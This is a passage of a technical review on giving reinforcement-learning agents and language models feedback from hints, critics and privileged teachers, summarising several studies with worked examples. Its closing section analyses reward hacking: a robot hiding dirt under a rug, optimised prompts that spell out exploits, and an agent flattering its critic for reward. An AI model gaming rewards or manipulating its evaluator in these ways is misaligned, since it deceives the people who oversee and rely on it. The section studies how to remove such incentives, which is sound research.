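Llama 3, a 70-billion-parameter language model, generated the hints and wrote out its reasoning before suggesting an action. The agents trained for 3 million steps on the simpler tasks and 5 million on the harder ones. For comparison, Jain and Grossmann trained other agents with hints from an oracle, BabyAI's own optimal planner.

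| Final success rate | GoToObj | OpenDoor | PickupLoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 100.0% | 74.2% | 17.2% |
| No hints, with the goal in words | 99.6% | 75.9% | 15.9% |
| Language-model hint every 5 steps | 100.0% | 75.0% | 29.5% |
| Language-model hint every 10 steps | 100.0% | 74.3% | 18.9% |
| Language-model hints, with the goal in words | 100.0% | 77.9% | 20.4% |
| Oracle hint every 5 steps | 100.0% | 96.4% | 42.1% |

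The hints clearly helped on PickupLoc, but most of the gain disappeared when they came every ten steps instead of every five. On OpenDoor, the gain of 0.8 points is too small to mean much. Agents without hints had a success rate of 75% there after 950,000 steps and 74.2% at the end, so the rate varied by about that much even without hints.

Learning speed, by contrast, improved most on GoToObj, the easiest task, where agents with hints learned about nine times as fast. On OpenDoor they reached 75% after 800,000 steps instead of 950,000.

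Better hints would have helped more. On OpenDoor, the oracle's hints raised success by 22 points, while the language model's raised it by less than one. But even with perfect hints every five steps, agents failed more than half the time on PickupLoc, so wrong hints can't be the only obstacle. The kind of hint also mattered. On GoToObj, subgoals such as "go next to the object" worked no better than no hints, even when the oracle supplied them.

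The 73% hint accuracy was measured on only 30 hints across all three tasks, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 88%, and it could be lower on PickupLoc than on the other two tasks. In the same check, the language model read the map correctly in 76% of cases, and in those cases its reasoning about the action was sound 84% of the time.

Jain and Grossmann describe the language model's input in two ways, so it is hard to tell whether its hints gave these agents new information or only helped them learn. In the text, the model receives an encoding of the state s, but in the published algorithm it receives an encoding of the observation o, which is what the agent sees.

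If the model has access to the state, a hint can reveal the location of an object outside the agent's view. "Turn left" may then mean that the target is on the left, and an agent that follows the hint can outperform any agent that has to search. This raises the best attainable return, and the optimal policy may then depend on the hints. If the model has access only to the observation, it has no more information about the room than the agent does, so its interpretation of the room can help the agent learn but can't raise the best attainable return.

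Even then, the hints could carry other information. The language model was given the goal, while the agent saw it only in the runs that added the goal in words. An agent that isn't told which door to open or which object to pick up can learn something about the goal from a hint, even if the model sees very little of the room. The model also received the agent's last five actions, which are new information to an agent without memory.

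A fairer comparison includes only agents that had the goal in words. Among these, hints raised success from 15.9% to 20.4% on PickupLoc, a gain of 4.5 points instead of 12.3, and from 75.9% to 77.9% on OpenDoor. The rest of the gain didn't necessarily come from revealing the goal, because agents without hints did no better when they had the goal in words and may not have learned to read it. An experiment could separate the two explanations by computing every hint from the agent's own view and giving both groups the goal in a form they can use.

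### Comments from a source that knows more

Earlier work in the same simulated rooms gave agents comments on what they had just done. McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Is Feedback All You Need?*, generated two kinds of feedback from templates. Rule Feedback explains why an action failed, for example because the door ahead is locked. Task Feedback tells the agent that it has completed part of its task and names the object involved. The agents learned from recordings of random behaviour in eight BabyAI tasks, then acted in rooms they hadn't seen.

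Agents were scored on the share of subgoals they completed. In one test, they were placed in new rooms of a familiar type and given a meaningless constant in place of feedback. For agents that could read the goal, training with both kinds of feedback raised the score in this test by 4.3 points on average. When these agents received the real feedback instead, their score fell by 7.2 points, to below that of agents that had never had feedback. Task Feedback alone had the opposite effect. Agents trained with it scored 1.3 points lower than those without feedback when given the constant, but gained 4.2 points when given the real feedback.

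McCallum and colleagues suggest that real feedback hurt because feedback in the test differed from feedback in training. This is plausible because a random agent walks into walls far more often than a trained one and so gets different comments.

GoToObj has a single subgoal, so Task Feedback arrives only when the run is over. Until then, the agent reads "No feedback available." at every step, which is no more informative than the meaningless constant. Yet agents trained on returns and Task Feedback scored about 14 points lower with the real feedback than with the constant, because they were reacting to the message's wording.

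In *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Xi, He and colleagues, 2024), the comments come from an expert program with access to the true state. Hindsight comments compare the agent's last action with the expert's, as in "You are getting too close to the enemy." Foresight comments turn the expert's next action into an instruction, such as "You should go left to avoid the enemy on the right." Both can reveal hidden facts. A foresight comment can point the agent towards something out of sight, and if a hindsight comment says the agent has gone the wrong way, that at least rules out one direction.

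The agents trained on recorded runs in four environments: two grid worlds, a text-based household and a simulated robot arm. Their average score was 37.95% with no language, 47.81% with hindsight and foresight comments in a fixed wording, and 57.95% when GPT-4 had rephrased the comments in many ways for training. Rephrasing adds no facts about the state, so about half of the total gain came from better understanding of the comments. The rest could come from the expert's extra knowledge, easier learning or both, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

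More frequent comments during the test steadily improved performance in all four environments. When Xi and colleagues gave trained agents misleading comments at every step, naming wrong actions or objects, the agents did about as well as those trained without language. This was far better than the collapse to −45 in the tiger problem. One likely reason is that these agents could see much of what they needed and could often recover from a wrong step, whereas opening the tiger's door ends the run.

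Feedback can also help greatly when its source has no information that the agent lacks. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that reads the same text as a language-model agent and writes an analysis with advice on what to do next. In ALFWorld, a text-based household where the agent has to find and use objects, the trained critic raised the agent's success rate from 24% to 50%. Before training, the same critic lowered it to 20%.

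A critique written from the agent's own context depends only on that context and perhaps some randomness, so it can't reveal where a cup is hidden. But the critic had learned from many games what tends to work. An ideal agent would already know this, but the actual agent, a 4-billion-parameter model that stayed fixed throughout, did not. A large rise in success is therefore poor evidence that feedback revealed a hidden state.

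Uninformative advice can also hurt larger models. On questions that required combining several passages, Kimi K3, a much larger model, was right 38.6% of the time alone and 30.2% of the time when it could consult an untrained critic running on the same model. Polezhaev and colleagues found that their small trained critic raised Kimi K3's accuracy to 51.0%.

### How accurate the advice is

In *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?*, Li and Zhong (2025) measured the accuracy of language-model feedback against optimal policies. Two of their tasks resemble Jain and Grossmann's, though the language model sees the whole layout. In one, an agent crosses four rooms to reach a goal, and in the other it fetches a key to unlock a door. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, named an optimal action 42% of the time in the first task and 44% in the second. DeepSeek R1, a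 model trained to reason at length, did so 78% and 99% of the time.

The four-room task has three possible actions, so a random guess would be right at least a third of the time, and Llama's hints, at 42% accuracy, give the agent little information. Jain and Grossmann reported 73% for a similar model in single rooms. Accuracy in one room layout is a poor guide to accuracy in another, even for the same kind of model.

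Judging an action is often easier than proposing one. In the four-room task, Llama correctly judged whether a given action was optimal 69% of the time. With a weak model, a designer may therefore do better to add judgments of the agent's last action to the observation than suggestions for its next one, although a judgment of the last action comes too late to change that action.

Accuracy also depends on what the designer tells the model. Li and Zhong tested R1 on a small grid with a cliff along one edge, where the best route is the shortest one. R1 named the best action 58% of the time without a description of how the grid works, and every time with a full description. When R1 judged other agents' actions on this grid, it sometimes marked the best move as wrong for not keeping well away from the cliff. That is a mistake about the reward, and a better view of the grid would not correct it.

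Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, asked a language model to write a program that gives advice in similar rooms. They used the program to produce example runs and guide exploration, but did not add its advice to the observation. When the program could use only the agent's limited view, it sometimes sent the agent in circles or made it alternate between two actions. For a task with a key, a locked door and a box, a program with access to the full state was optimal. This program also had ready-made commands such as "go to the key", so the extra information was not its only advantage.

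Li and Zhong tested four language models on a simulated robot arm using text descriptions, and none of them named the right movement more than 1% of the time. A hint that is always wrong is useful when there are only two choices, as in the coin bet. But the arm has many possible movements, so ruling out one barely helps the agent choose.

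## Feedback present in training and absent in use

A company can pay experts to criticise a model's answers during training, but its users want a correct answer on the first try. Losing the feedback can hurt an agent's performance, as it did in the tiger problem for an agent that had come to rely on truthful hints. A designer who plans to withdraw feedback has to decide whether to judge the agent by its performance with feedback or without it.

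### Two objectives

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, define both for a language model that answers a question, reads a written critique and tries again. Let x0 be the question, y0 the first answer and c0 the critique. The model then reads a longer prompt x1, which contains all three, and writes a second answer y1. Each answer earns a reward between 0 and 1 for how well it answers the original question. Training can maximise the expected total over all turns,

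J_multi = E[r0 + r1 + …],

or the expected reward of the first answer alone,

J_single = E[r0].

The model writes its first answer before any critique arrives, so J_single measures how well it will do when the critic is gone.

Raising J_multi need not improve the first answer, even though J_multi includes r0. The conversation usually stops as soon as an answer is right, as it did in most of Song and colleagues' experiments. If later rewards count in full, a model that is right on the first try and a model that is right on the second both get 1. If the critic is so good that the second answer is always right, the first answer has no effect on J_multi.

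Training with feedback can even make the first answer worse. Suppose a model can either guess, which is right half the time, or write out a derivation, which is right 40% of the time. The critic can fully correct a wrong derivation but can only reject a wrong guess, and the next guess is again right half the time. Over two turns, the expected reward is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 for the derivation and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 for guessing. The policy that maximises J_multi therefore writes the derivation, and its J_single is 0.4, whereas guessing would give 0.5.

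### Training on the second answers

In Song and colleagues' first remedy, self-distillation, the model with feedback teaches the same model without it. The model writes a first answer, reads the critique and writes a second answer. Training then adjusts the probability of that second answer given the question alone, π(y1 | x0).

The second answers come from the policy that has read the critique, so their average reward measures performance with feedback. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each reward by a ratio of probabilities. When y1 comes from π(· | x1),

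E[π(y1 | x0) / π(y1 | x1) × R(x0, y1)] = Σ π(y | x0) × R(x0, y),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The denominator cancels the probability of having sampled y1, and what remains is J_single for that question. For this to work, every answer that the model might give without the critique must still have some probability with it.

In the coin bet, a right call wins 1 and a wrong call loses 1.2, so an agent that can't see the coin should decline. Suppose the critique reveals the result, and the model then calls correctly 99% of the time and wrongly 1% of the time. Without the critique, it calls at random. Each call is weighted by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it, so a right call has a weight of 0.5 / 0.99, or about 0.505, and a wrong call has a weight of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. The weighted average is 0.99 × 0.505 − 0.01 × 50 × 1.2 = −0.1, which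 is the true value of calling at random. If the model never called wrongly after reading the critique, the data would contain no losses and the estimate would be +0.5.

Training also subtracts a baseline from each reward, so that only answers better than the baseline become more likely. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. For second answers, this method fails when the feedback works well. If each second answer has a 0.95 probability of being right, all the answers in a group of eight are right 66% of the time. Every reward then equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the group, even if all eight first answers were wrong.

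Song and colleagues therefore take the baseline from the first answers. If two of the eight were right, the baseline is 0.25, and each right second answer has an advantage of 0.75. That advantage is zero only when the first answers are all right too. Song and colleagues also considered subtracting each attempt's own first reward, but this is usually noisier and gives an advantage of zero whenever both answers were right.

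With importance weights, the new baseline doesn't change the average gradient, because its value is fixed before the model writes the second answer and the probabilities of all answers add up to 1.

The weights cause more trouble because the ratio for a long answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, which can be enormous. On AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a school mathematics competition, the logarithm of the ratio averaged 142 per answer, which corresponds to a factor of about 10^62. A few answers with such large weights would outweigh all the others. Clipping the ratio to a range around 1 limits this, but training remained unstable. In tests on logic puzzles and mathematics, leaving the weights out gave the best results, and the final method omits them.

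| How training estimates the gradient | Equals the gradient of J_single on average? | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights, baseline from first answers | Yes | Extreme for long answers |
| Full weights, baseline from second answers | Yes, up to a constant factor | Extreme, and often no signal when feedback works well |
| Clipped weights | No | Limited by the clipping |
| No weights | No | Lowest |

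So the final method does not optimise J_single exactly. Whether this matters depends on what the critique reveals. Suppose a question has one right answer, which the model gives 10% of the time without the critique and 80% of the time with it. The exact gradient with respect to the log-odds of the right answer is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Without weights and with a baseline of 0.1, the expected gradient is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.65. Both gradients make the right answer more likely, but the unweighted one is biased and about seven times larger.

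With the covered coin, the bias favors the wrong action. Nearly all the second answers are winning calls and none decline, so training makes the model call more often. Without the critique, it calls at random and loses 0.1 per bet. Song and colleagues also add ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers, but with a coefficient of only 0.1, it would counteract the bias weakly.

### Predicting the critique

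Their other method, feedback modelling, gives the model an additional task. Shown a question and its own answer, the model must predict what the critic wrote. Training maximises

J_multi − λL,

where L is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual critique, and λ was 0.2.

The model predicts the critique under a separate prompt, so a flexible enough model could predict every critique perfectly and still answer questions in any way at all. The extra term therefore doesn't have to change which answers are optimal. It helps because a real model uses the same parameters for both tasks, and learning to predict "you assumed what you were trying to prove" may make it less likely to make that mistake in its answers.

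Critiques are most valuable when rewards are rare. Before training, the model solved one of the test tasks about once in a thousand attempts, and every failed attempt got the same reward of zero. Song and colleagues prove that the number of attempts needed to find even the direction of an improvement is inversely proportional to the success rate. But every failed attempt also gets a critique. Their analysis shows that predicting critiques changes the model's internal representation, but it covers only the start of training and doesn't show that predicting critiques raises the reward.

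The model can also use its predicted critiques to revise its answers when the real critic is no longer available. In tests of up to five rounds, this self-criticism raised accuracy, but the improvement levelled off after a few rounds.

### What remained without the critic

Song and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the critic. The table shows scores for the first answer, before any critique. Both single-turn and multi-turn training use GRPO, and multi-turn training also puts the feedback in the context.

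| Task | Before training | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| AIME24 (DAPO) | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
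| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| AIME24 (DeepMath) | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| LitBench (1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (1 to 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The top three tasks are puzzles, the next four rows are mathematics tests with the training data in brackets, and the last two are writing tasks that a language model graded.

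In Knights and Knaves, the model has to work out who is lying. Multi-turn training raised its second-answer score to 0.636, but its first answers were no better than after single-turn training. In Shortest Path, second answers reached 0.836 and first answers only 0.384. One would expect these results if J_multi gives the model little reason to improve its first answer.

Binary Matrix, in which the model gives each cell's distance to the nearest zero, is the exception. Multi-turn training alone raised the score of the first answers to 0.950, compared with 0.125 for single-turn training. Song and colleagues don't explain why, but maximising J_multi can still improve the first answer, because the same parameters produce both answers and a skill learned for one can carry over to the other. Almost all of the skill carried over here, since the second answers scored only slightly higher, at 0.978.

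The new methods made the model less dependent on the critic in some tasks but not in others. In Knights and Knaves, the difference between second and first answers was 0.28 after multi-turn training and 0.03 after feedback modelling. On MATH500 with the DAPO training data, it was 0.17 and 0.20. Feedback modelling raised both scores there without bringing them closer together. (Part of the difference comes from having a second try, not from the critique.)

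The content of the critique also mattered. Self-distillation did clearly worse when Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a sentence marking the answer only as correct or incorrect.

### Teachers who know too much

The covered coin is an example of a general problem. A teacher with more information than the student can recommend actions that are right given what the teacher knows, but that the student cannot know to choose from what it observes. *Better than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) studies this problem with a method called LEAP.

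A LEAP student first learns from demonstrations and then attempts tasks by itself. A teacher, GPT-4o, rewrites the student's reasoning and actions in the failed runs. The teacher has privileged information, which is available in training but not in use. In ALFWorld, the text-based household, this includes where the objects are and which actions are best. The student trains on the corrections, then tries again and gets new ones.

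Suppose the student is opening drawers one by one to find a phone that is on a desk. The teacher could write "go to desk 1, because the phone is there", but the student won't know where the phone is in the next house. The teacher could instead write that phones are often on desks, so it makes sense to search desks before drawers. The student can use this advice in any house. Choudhury and Sodhi therefore instruct the teacher to use the privileged information without revealing it.

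Their main theorem gives a lower limit on what the student can achieve. After N rounds, at least one of the student policies satisfies

student's reward per step ≥ teacher's reward per step − H × (ε + δ),

where H measures how much a single departure from the teacher can cost and δ is a training error that shrinks as N grows. The remaining term, ε, is the realizability gap. It is the average distance between the teacher's action probabilities, given the full state, and those of the best student policy, given only what the student has observed.

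More training doesn't shrink ε. If a teacher who sees the coin always calls it correctly, and the student can only call at random, the distance between their policies is |1 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.5| = 1 on every bet. Giving the teacher more information raises its reward, which helps the student, but can also raise ε.

To test this trade-off, Choudhury and Sodhi prompted five teachers, each to use more privileged information than the last. Before the teachers' corrections, the student succeeded in 65.7% of unfamiliar ALFWorld games. After one round of corrections, its success rate was 73.1% with the most restrained teacher, 91% with the middle teacher, and 5.2% with the teacher that used the information most freely.

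After three rounds, the standard version of LEAP raised success to 91.8%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-4o playing without privileged information. The student, an 8-billion-parameter model, also reached 91.8% when it acted as its own privileged teacher, so the extra information about the house seems to have mattered more than the teacher's general ability. The gains over GPT-4o were smaller in other settings. In a test of shell commands, for example, a 70-billion-parameter student scored 71.8% and GPT-4o scored 71.3%.

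Recordings of a better-informed expert have another weakness. An expert who can see a mug walks straight to it, so the recordings contain no examples of searching. The expert's last action also predicts the next one very well. If the mug is always far to the left or far to the right, a step left always follows a step left. A student that copies this may take its first step at random and then keep going in that direction, as though its own guess were evidence of where the mug is. Choudhury and Sodhi call this the latching effect and mention that it is common in automated driving.

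Swamy and colleagues (2022) show that a student has to interact with the environment to avoid relying on its own last action, and that making better use of recordings isn't enough. When a teacher corrects the student on paths the student chose, a correction follows a wrong first step, so the student's last action stops being a reliable guide. The guarantees for such methods assume that the student can eventually match the expert. This is reasonable if the student can find the mug by searching, but not if the coin stays covered until the bet is over.

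### Keeping the extra information out of the policy

A designer can also use privileged information without training the student to copy a teacher. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, distinguish policy distillation, which turns a fully informed policy into one that uses only the limited view, from privileged value learning, which uses the extra information only to estimate values. Asymmetric actor-critic methods use privileged value learning. The actor, which chooses the actions, receives only the information it will have in use. The critic, which estimates returns, also receives the hidden state and is no longer needed after training.

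Suppose an agent may be in an easy room, where it earns about 0.9 whatever it does, or a hard room, where it earns about 0.1. A critic without information about the room would predict 0.5, so every action in the easy room would appear 0.4 better than expected. A critic with that information predicts 0.9 or 0.1, so the remaining differences between reward and prediction are mostly due to the agent's actions.

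Using this prediction as a baseline leaves the objective unchanged. Let b be the baseline for a state s and a history h of observations. The actor's probabilities depend only on h, so the average effect of the baseline on the gradient is

b × Σ π(a | h) × ∇ log π(a | h) = b × ∇ Σ π(a | h) = 0,

since the probabilities always add up to 1. This is the same reason why Song and colleagues could take their baseline from the first answers. With the covered coin, the critic may see the result, but the actor still loses 1.2 on half of its calls and learns to decline.

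The argument applies only when the learner uses the critic's estimate as a baseline. Many learners also use the estimate in place of rewards that haven't arrived yet. The critic then needs the agent's history as well as the state, because an agent that has already found the mug will do better from the same position than one that is still looking.

### Correcting the first answer token by token

Other methods from 2026 use distillation but skip the second answer. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), the model writes an answer y to a question x and receives feedback f, such as an error message. The same model then reads its original answer again with the feedback in context. Each token gets the advantage

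log [π(token | x, f, earlier tokens) / π(token | x, earlier tokens)].

In one example, the model has to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The feedback makes the "+ 1" at the end of the range less likely. If its probability fell from 0.9 to 0.09, its advantage would be ln 0.1, or about −2.3. Tokens whose probability stays the same get an advantage of 0.

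On 131 programming problems, the method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many attempts. But it depends on the model's ability to use feedback, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Hübotter and colleagues state that their advantages are biased with respect to the expected reward. The objective only makes the model without feedback resemble the model with feedback, and doesn't include the reward. The researchers also tested a weighted average of these advantages and GRPO's unbiased ones. The average helped the smallest model but slightly hurt larger ones.

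The trade-off in LEAP applies here too. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model complete solutions to mathematics problems. Its answers shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900, and words such as "wait" and "perhaps" fell from 183 per answer to 9. They then trained the original model on 800 correct answers written with access to the solution. Its score on AIME24 fell from 54.8% to 20.2%, compared with 51.0% after training on 800 correct answers written without the solution.

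Their explanation is that a model doesn't need to express doubt or check for mistakes once it has read the solution, and a student that copies it loses these habits. This is plausible, but the answers written with the solution were also about a sixth as long, so the comparison doesn't separate the loss of doubt from the loss of reasoning in general. Token-by-token self-distillation with full solutions also reduced the AIME24 score, by about 40%. In chemistry, however, Hübotter and colleagues found shorter answers and higher accuracy. Kim and colleagues suggest that confident shortcuts work when the tasks are similar, but not when the model has to solve unfamiliar problems.

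### Writing feedback that the model can absorb

If a complete solution is too far from what the student would write, feedback can stay closer to the student's attempt. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, had a critic copy the correct steps of each attempt word for word and rewrite only the wrong ones. With a reference solution in context, nearly every token of a correct attempt got a negative advantage, because the reference used different words or another method. With the step-by-step critique, the correct steps got positive advantages and the negative ones clustered around the mistake. When the critic wrote only "This step is correct" instead of copying the step, the correct steps again got negative advantages.

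The model then answered each test problem 12 times without feedback. On average, 19.7% of its answers were right after GRPO, 30.6% after self-distillation from reference solutions and 35.8% after self-distillation from step-by-step critiques. But there were only 30 test problems, so the difference between the two kinds of self-distillation amounts to fewer than two problems. Kara and Ersoy also used the same 30 problems to choose the best checkpoint for each measure, which inflates the scores of all three methods. The evidence that self-distillation from critiques works better than GRPO is stronger than the evidence that it works better than self-distillation from reference solutions.

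The critic also saw the reference solution, so both kinds of feedback drew on the same privileged information and differed mainly in how they presented it. In its web article about the study, *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Gensyn notes that step-by-step critiques take the most resources to produce. They need a capable critic for every new attempt, whereas a reference solution can be reused.

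Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, take the opposite approach by removing the details of the attempt. After reading an answer, their coach writes general advice for similar tasks, such as replacing vague praise in a travel guide with specific sights and smells. A copy of the model reads this advice, and the student learns to match the copy's token probabilities without reading the advice itself.

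The coach method was compared with reinforcement learning on a score from 1 to 10 from the same feedback model. When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was its own coach, its win rate on one unfamiliar test rose from 34.5% to 40.0% with the coach method and to 37.3% with reinforcement learning. The coach method won most of the comparisons, but with GPT-4o giving the feedback, reinforcement learning did slightly better on that test, by 38.2% to 37.4%.

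General advice also worked better than raw critiques. In an experiment with a smaller model, raw critiques improved answers to the kind of request used in training, but accuracy on a separate instruction-following test fell from 68.0% to 64.6%. With general advice, it was 68.8%. Ye and colleagues think a model with a critique in its context starts to write like a critic, and that the student copies this.

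They also point out that their student is trained to match the distribution of the model when given the advice, not to maximise a reward. Even perfect training would therefore not guarantee an optimal policy for the original task. It would produce a student that behaves as if it had the advice, which is only as good as the advice and the model's use of it.

### When the missing feedback is the reward

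An ordinary agent no longer needs its reward signal after training, because its policy depends only on what it observes. Vamplew and Foale point out an exception for some agents that combine several objectives with a non-linear rule. The best action for such an agent can depend on how much reward of each kind it has already collected, so designers add these running totals to its observation. If the rewards stop after training, the agent can't update the totals.

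In their example, the agent has two objectives, and the utility of a run is the smaller of the two reward totals. The agent first chooses between a risky and a safe option. The risky option gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the agent then chooses whether to add (4, 0) or (0, 4). If it sees the first reward, it adds the other one and ends with (4, 4), for a utility of 4. The safe option always leads to (3, 3), for a utility of 3.

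An agent trained with visible rewards therefore takes the risk. If the rewards are then hidden, it chooses wrongly half the time. Those wrong choices end in (8, 0) or (0, 8), which have a utility of 0, so its average utility falls to 2. The best policy without visible rewards is to take the safe option.

In a fully observed task with a single reward, a record of past rewards can't improve the best policy, but it can here because the utility also depends on the past.

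This can be a problem for robots, whose rewards may come from motion-capture equipment or thermal cameras that exist only in the laboratory. Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards and using its predictions after deployment. But for the risky option the model would predict the average, (2, 2), so the agent couldn't tell which reward it had received. If the designer added the predictions only after training, the agent would still get an average of 2. If the designer uses them during training as well, the agent can learn to take the safe option.

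## Reward hacking through each channel

A reward can be available throughout training and use and still be the wrong one. Reward hacking means scoring high on the reward as written while failing at what its designer wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise by comparing the true reward with a proxy, the reward that the agent maximises. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

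J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is a policy's expected return. Moving from π to π′ then looks like progress but makes things worse.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the two reward functions never rank two cleaning plans in opposite orders.

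This robot has only eight plans, but Skalse and colleagues proved a result for policies that can choose actions at random with any probabilities. In that setting, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies equally. Potential-based shaping meets the first condition because it preserves the whole ranking.

A bonus can leave the optimal policy unchanged and still change how other policies rank. In the three-state task, a bonus of 0.3 for each forward move leaves finishing best, circling second and standing still last. But it reverses the ranking of two other agents. One hesitates half the time at s0, the other turns back half the time at s1, and each otherwise goes forward. The first gets more task reward (0.73 versus 0.68), but the second gets more once the bonus is added (1.41 versus 1.25).

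*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition too restrictive and proposes a threshold for the true reward. Under the resulting definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states formally, a proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if its best policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. In the three-state task, a reference policy that chooses at random has a true return of 0.44. A proxy with a bonus of 0.3 is not hackable against this reference, because its best policy still finishes. If the bonus is 0.5, the best policy circles and has a true return of −0.47, so the proxy is hackable.

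### Flaws in the task reward

Advice in the reward can create a gap between what the agent maximises and the task reward, as it did for the bicycle rider. Feedback in the observation adds no reward term to exploit, so it can't create this gap. The claim that it avoids reward hacking is right about this gap, but the task reward is usually a proxy too, and the agent can still exploit any flaw in it.

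In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built an environment with a flaw of this kind. A robot on a 5 × 5 grid is meant to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so covering dirt with a rug counts as much as removing it. Over 20 layouts, a hand-written policy that covered the dirt scored 24.0 and delivered none of it to the bin. A policy that cleaned as intended scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 pieces on average.

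Osei then trained an agent on the sensor's reward, with potential-based shaping to guide it towards the dirt and the bin. Its final policy covered two pieces of dirt, delivered none and scored 23, only 3 more than an untouched room. This shaping preserves the best policies for the sensor's reward, including those that hide the dirt.

Advice in the observation would also preserve reward hacks. A critic could write "take it to the bin" at every step, but carrying dirt to the bin takes longer than covering it, so an agent trained on the sensor's reward would get less reward by obeying.

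Changing the reward helped. Osei subtracted 2 for each piece of dirt that the agent covered or was still carrying at the end. In this small world, the number of penalized pieces equals the sensor's count of resolved dirt minus the number of deliveries. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two pieces. It also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

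Good feedback can also make a flaw worth exploiting. Suppose s0 in the three-state task has a keypad with a bug. Entering the one correct code out of 1,000 gives a reward of 5, any other code gives nothing, and any entry ends the run. The code changes every run. A blind guess has an expected return of 0.005, so finishing the task, with a return of 0.9, is still best. If a message in the observation contains the code, the best policy is to enter it. The best attainable return rises from 0.9 to 5, and the agent never finishes the designer's task. If the code were the same in every run, entering it would be optimal even without the message, which would only save the agent from having to search for the code.

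Text alone can lead a model to such flaws. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used a program that rewrites a language model's instructions to raise the model's reward without changing its weights. In environments with exploitable rewards, the optimised instructions described the exploits in plain language. A critic trained on the same reward could end up writing the same things, although this program was searching for reward rather than giving advice.

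This legibility makes unwanted behaviour easier to remove from text than from weights. Biddulph and Carroll deleted the descriptions of unwanted behaviour before using the model, which improved its behaviour and preserved the legitimate gains. But text isn't always the safer place to optimise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares optimisation through weights, through selection among several outputs and through prompts. Which method is most vulnerable to reward hacking depends on both how far each moves a model from its original behaviour and which outputs the evaluator misjudges.

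### What an agent gains by influencing its critic

So far the agent has had no way to influence the critic. Suppose now that it can use one step at s0 to win her over, for the usual reward of −0.1. She approves only of forward moves until the agent does this, and then approves of everything.

If the critic's approval adds a bonus of 0.3, an agent that leaves her alone should finish, for a return of 0.3 + 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.47. Once she approves of everything, circling returns V = 0.3 + 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.9V), or about 2.53. Winning her over and then circling returns −0.1 + 0.9 × 2.53 = 2.17, which is more than finishing. A bonus small enough to be safe with an honest critic is therefore unsafe when the agent can influence her.

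If her approval goes into the observation and the three conditions hold, this manoeuvre gains nothing. The value of taking action a in state s is

E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′, f′)] = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

because the optimal value does not depend on the feedback f′. The agent's influence on f′ has dropped out. Winning the critic over only wastes a step, which lowers the return from 0.9 to 0.71.

Potential-based shaping also removes the incentive, if the designer uses the critic's scores as potentials and gets their timing right. The total extra reward then depends only on her first score, which the agent can't change. Suppose that score is 0, and flattery permanently raises her score to 10. The agent receives 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 immediately, then loses 1 at every later step. The discounted total of those losses is 9, which cancels the gain.

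| Where the critic's approval goes | Finish at once | Win her over first, then do what pays best |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus of 0.3 | 1.47 | 2.17 |
| A potential that starts at 0 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| The observation | 0.90 | 0.71 |

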